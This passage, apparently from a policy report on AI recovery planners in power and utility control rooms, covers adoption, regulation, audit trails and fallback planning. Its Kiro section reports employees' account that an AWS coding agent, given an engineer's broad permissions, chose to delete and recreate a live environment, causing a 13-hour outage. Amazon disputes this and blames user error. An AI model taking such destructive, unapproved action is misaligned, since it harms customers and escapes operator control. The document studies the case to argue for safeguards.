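|---|---|---|
| CAISO, planned outages | routine | advises; reviewers decide |
| Consolidated Edison, inspections and equipment problems | routine | finds and flags problems |
| PG&E, nuclear plant documents | announced in 2024 | finds information |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, overloads | design | recommends actions and tests them |
| Google, critical cloud operations | in use | acts after an engineer approves |
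| Google, minor cloud incidents | in use | acts alone in defined cases |

AI may be moving from advising operators to carrying out actions itself. In the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert Lee writes that early adopters are moving AI into the control loop, where software directly affects a physical process. He says some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mining. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for such sites, and he names no adopters, so the article is weak evidence of how common this is.

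### The Kiro case

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting 13-hour interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending.

Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers also did not get a second person's approval, which was normally required. One senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

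Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon as saying that the region was in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting.

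The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's public reply explains why the agent was able to delete a working environment, but not why it would choose to. The employees' account covers both. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but one who knew that customers were using it would probably have hesitated. Amazon's review of the incident is internal, so only Amazon can settle the question.

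The dispute over a second incident is sharper. Three employees said another Amazon tool, Q Developer, was involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Without a published record, outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon and the employees disagree about the facts or only about what counts as AWS.

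Neither incident came close to the DynamoDB outage of October 2025. The Kiro case is still useful to operators because both accounts point to missing safeguards:

- **Narrower permissions.** The agent could do whatever the engineer's role allowed. If a planner used the shift engineer's login, it could close S9 even though its task was only to restore F1.
- **A second approval.** Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.
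- **A closed list of actions.** The cloud repair systems by Bindschaedler and by Chen and colleagues do not let an agent delete a whole environment, whatever it concludes.

By default, Kiro asks for approval before acting, but this did not prevent the interruption. Operators should therefore enforce approval in the system that receives the commands, where neither the agent's settings nor an engineer's role can switch it off.

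### Could a utility reconstruct what happened?

Amazon had enough information to write an internal review, but many utilities might not. An expert interviewed by Wilden said that most "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement rather than a count, but other evidence suggests the same. According to Wilden, outputs that nobody can audit are one obstacle to wider use.

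In a 2026 survey cited in the Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, 68% of respondents could not clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from people's. The survey covered businesses in general, and industrial sites often start from a worse position. Lee points out that many collect too little data from their control equipment to find the cause of any failure. An agent on such a site would add more decisions to trace where records are already poor.

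On 17 September 2026, New York State's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Its order gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and systems that fail under unfamiliar conditions.

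The order defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", according to Utility Dive. This definition therefore includes a planner that only drafts switching steps. Because the order also covers water companies, the inventories should show whether any of these companies uses a language model to advise on treatment or pumping.

An inventory is easier to produce than an audit trail, but it may still be incomplete. The power-plant services firm NAES notes that many AI functions will arrive inside vendor-managed platforms, so a utility may not know about all of them. Even a complete inventory would show only that a control room has a planner, not what inputs the planner had when it proposed closing S7. The commission could find out more by picking one past recommendation from each utility and asking for the inputs, the checks and the name of the person who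 approved it.

### What binds and what only advises

Few of the rules that apply to a recovery planner mention language models. Most regulate the equipment, people or safety functions around the planner.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Does it reach a planner that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| US and Australian-led guidance on AI in OT | voluntary | yes |
| NIST's critical infrastructure profile | voluntary, still in development | probably |
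| New York order | binding on the state's utilities, but only requires disclosure | yes |
| North American grid reliability standards | binding on the high-voltage grid | indirectly |
| US nuclear regulations | binding | indirectly |
| IEC 61508, on functional safety | binding where a law, regulator or contract adopts it | only if a safety function relies on it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | binding from 2 December 2027 | only if it counts as a safety component |

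The most specific advice comes from guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025. It distinguishes passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. Operators can put recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. Active systems call for more caution because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

- **Oversight:** involve operators and engineers in critical decisions, and limit active control by AI without a person in the loop.
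- **Logs:** record inputs, outputs and times, and give the AI system an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.
- **Testing:** start on equipment built for testing, move to realistic installations that are not in service, and only then test in live operation.
- **Fallback:** set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control.

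The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI system no permanent way in. Under such a design, a planner would read a copy of the switch sensor data outside the control network instead of querying the sensors directly. In the log entry for S7, the planner sent the command itself, which requires a route back into the control network. It would need no such route if an engineer read the plan on one screen and gave the command on the existing console. For a first deployment, having the engineer give the command is safer and adds only a few seconds per switch.

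*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces that NIST is preparing more detailed guidance to help operators specify what they need from AI developers. The guidance will cover predictable behaviour, rigorous testing, explanations and fail-safe operation. Examples include diagnostic assistants that give auditable reasons for their recommendations, and agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously within tested limits, so NIST evidently doesn't intend to confine AI to advice. The document is a short outline of at most four pages and doesn't set requirements, so an operator can't yet use it to judge a planner.

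On the high-voltage grid, the binding rules come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standards require certified operators in the control room, a plan for losing the control centre, and a plan for restoring power after a blackout. The transmission operator must verify the restoration plan by simulation, testing or analysis of real events. Important control centres must keep security logs for at least 90 days, but those logs are meant for detecting intrusions and would not show what a planner had read. None of these requirements prohibits an advisory planner, and the transmission operator remains responsible for any switching its staff do on the planner's advice. The local feeders in the example would mostly fall outside these standards.

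NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, summarised by the American Public Power Association, but it is not binding. *AI in the Control Room*, from the training company HSI, points out that NERC's security standards were not written for AI that keeps learning or changes often. A utility therefore has to decide for itself who approves a new version of the model and what tests that version must pass first.

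Nuclear rules are stricter about who may act. US regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to work the reactor controls. They also require quality assurance for safety-related equipment, including controlled tests and lasting records. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions if no action within those conditions would adequately protect the public, but a licensed senior operator must approve. If a planner suggested such a step, it would still need that operator's approval.

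Functional-safety standards apply to equipment that has to work when something dangerous happens, such as an automatic shutdown valve. The general standard, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that rarely has to act, level 2 allows failure on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, and level 3 on fewer than 1 in 1,000. Supporting those rates by testing alone would take about 300 independent runs without a failure for level 2, and about 3,000 for level 3. The standard also requires documented development, independent assessment and a defined safe state. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

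A planner can stay outside the standard as long as the interlocks and protective relays work without it. This can change through habit. For example, engineers may stop checking the permit tags because the planner always mentions open permits. The crew's safety then depends on software that nobody has assessed for that purpose.

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself, and classes it as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. From then on, providers must manage risks, test the system, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. They must also make the system robust, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to do this. Organisations that use such a system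 must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

Whether these duties apply to an advisory planner depends on whether it counts as a safety component, and calling it "advisory" doesn't settle that. The Act's original 2024 text includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. A planner that wrongly proposes "close S9" endangers the L4 crew if an engineer's approval is the only check before the switch is closed. If an independent permit check blocks the command, the operator has a better argument that the planner is not a safety component.

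### How fast should operators move?

Supporters of faster adoption argue that waiting also has drawbacks. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) write in *Cognito Framework Workbook* that ageing equipment and the spread of small generators demand faster decisions than traditional methods can deliver. Utilities, however, tend not to take new technology beyond pilots. *Why can't utilities innovate?* (Roberts, 2026), a podcast with guests from PG&E and Microsoft, attributes this to every utility wanting to be third to try something. Quinn Nakayama of PG&E proposes paying one utility to go first.

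The case is strongest for cyberattacks, because attackers can act without waiting for approval. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, says that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Some of its 18 recommendations would make it easier to use AI-based defences in OT. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* goes further, describing "zero-touch recovery" for computing services, in which software fixes common failures and people handle only new ones.

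That goal suits a cloud service whose components can restart in seconds much better than it suits a power line with a crew on it. The promised benefits are also uncertain, since Jones and colleagues cite cross-industry data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. Nakayama's proposal could help with this if the payment were conditional on the first utility publishing its planner's errors, refusals and near misses, so that others could learn from the trial instead of repeating it.

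Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They want operators and governments to add safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

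The comparison holds best for planners that become part of daily work. A control room can easily switch off an advisory tool in its first month, but after five years some of the staff may never have restored a feeder without it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends bounded autonomy for AI in critical infrastructure on technical grounds. It argues that AI copes with the kinds of uncertainty represented in its training data but struggles with cascading failures. Operators would also most want help with a plan during such failures.

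Pendleton and colleagues point to another problem, which is that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run. This matters especially for recovery, because a large blackout can cut off the electricity, cooling or communications link that a model in a remote data centre needs. Lee adds that a supplier might withdraw a product or go out of business. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask whether a product can run on their own premises without constant internet access, and to keep control over when its AI features are on.

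Control room staff can test this dependence in an afternoon by disconnecting the planner without warning during a simulated outage. They then measure how long the shift engineer takes to restore the hospital section using the network diagram, the permit tags and the playbook. If that takes longer than the hospital's generators can run, the staff need more practice or a better playbook before they rely on the planner.
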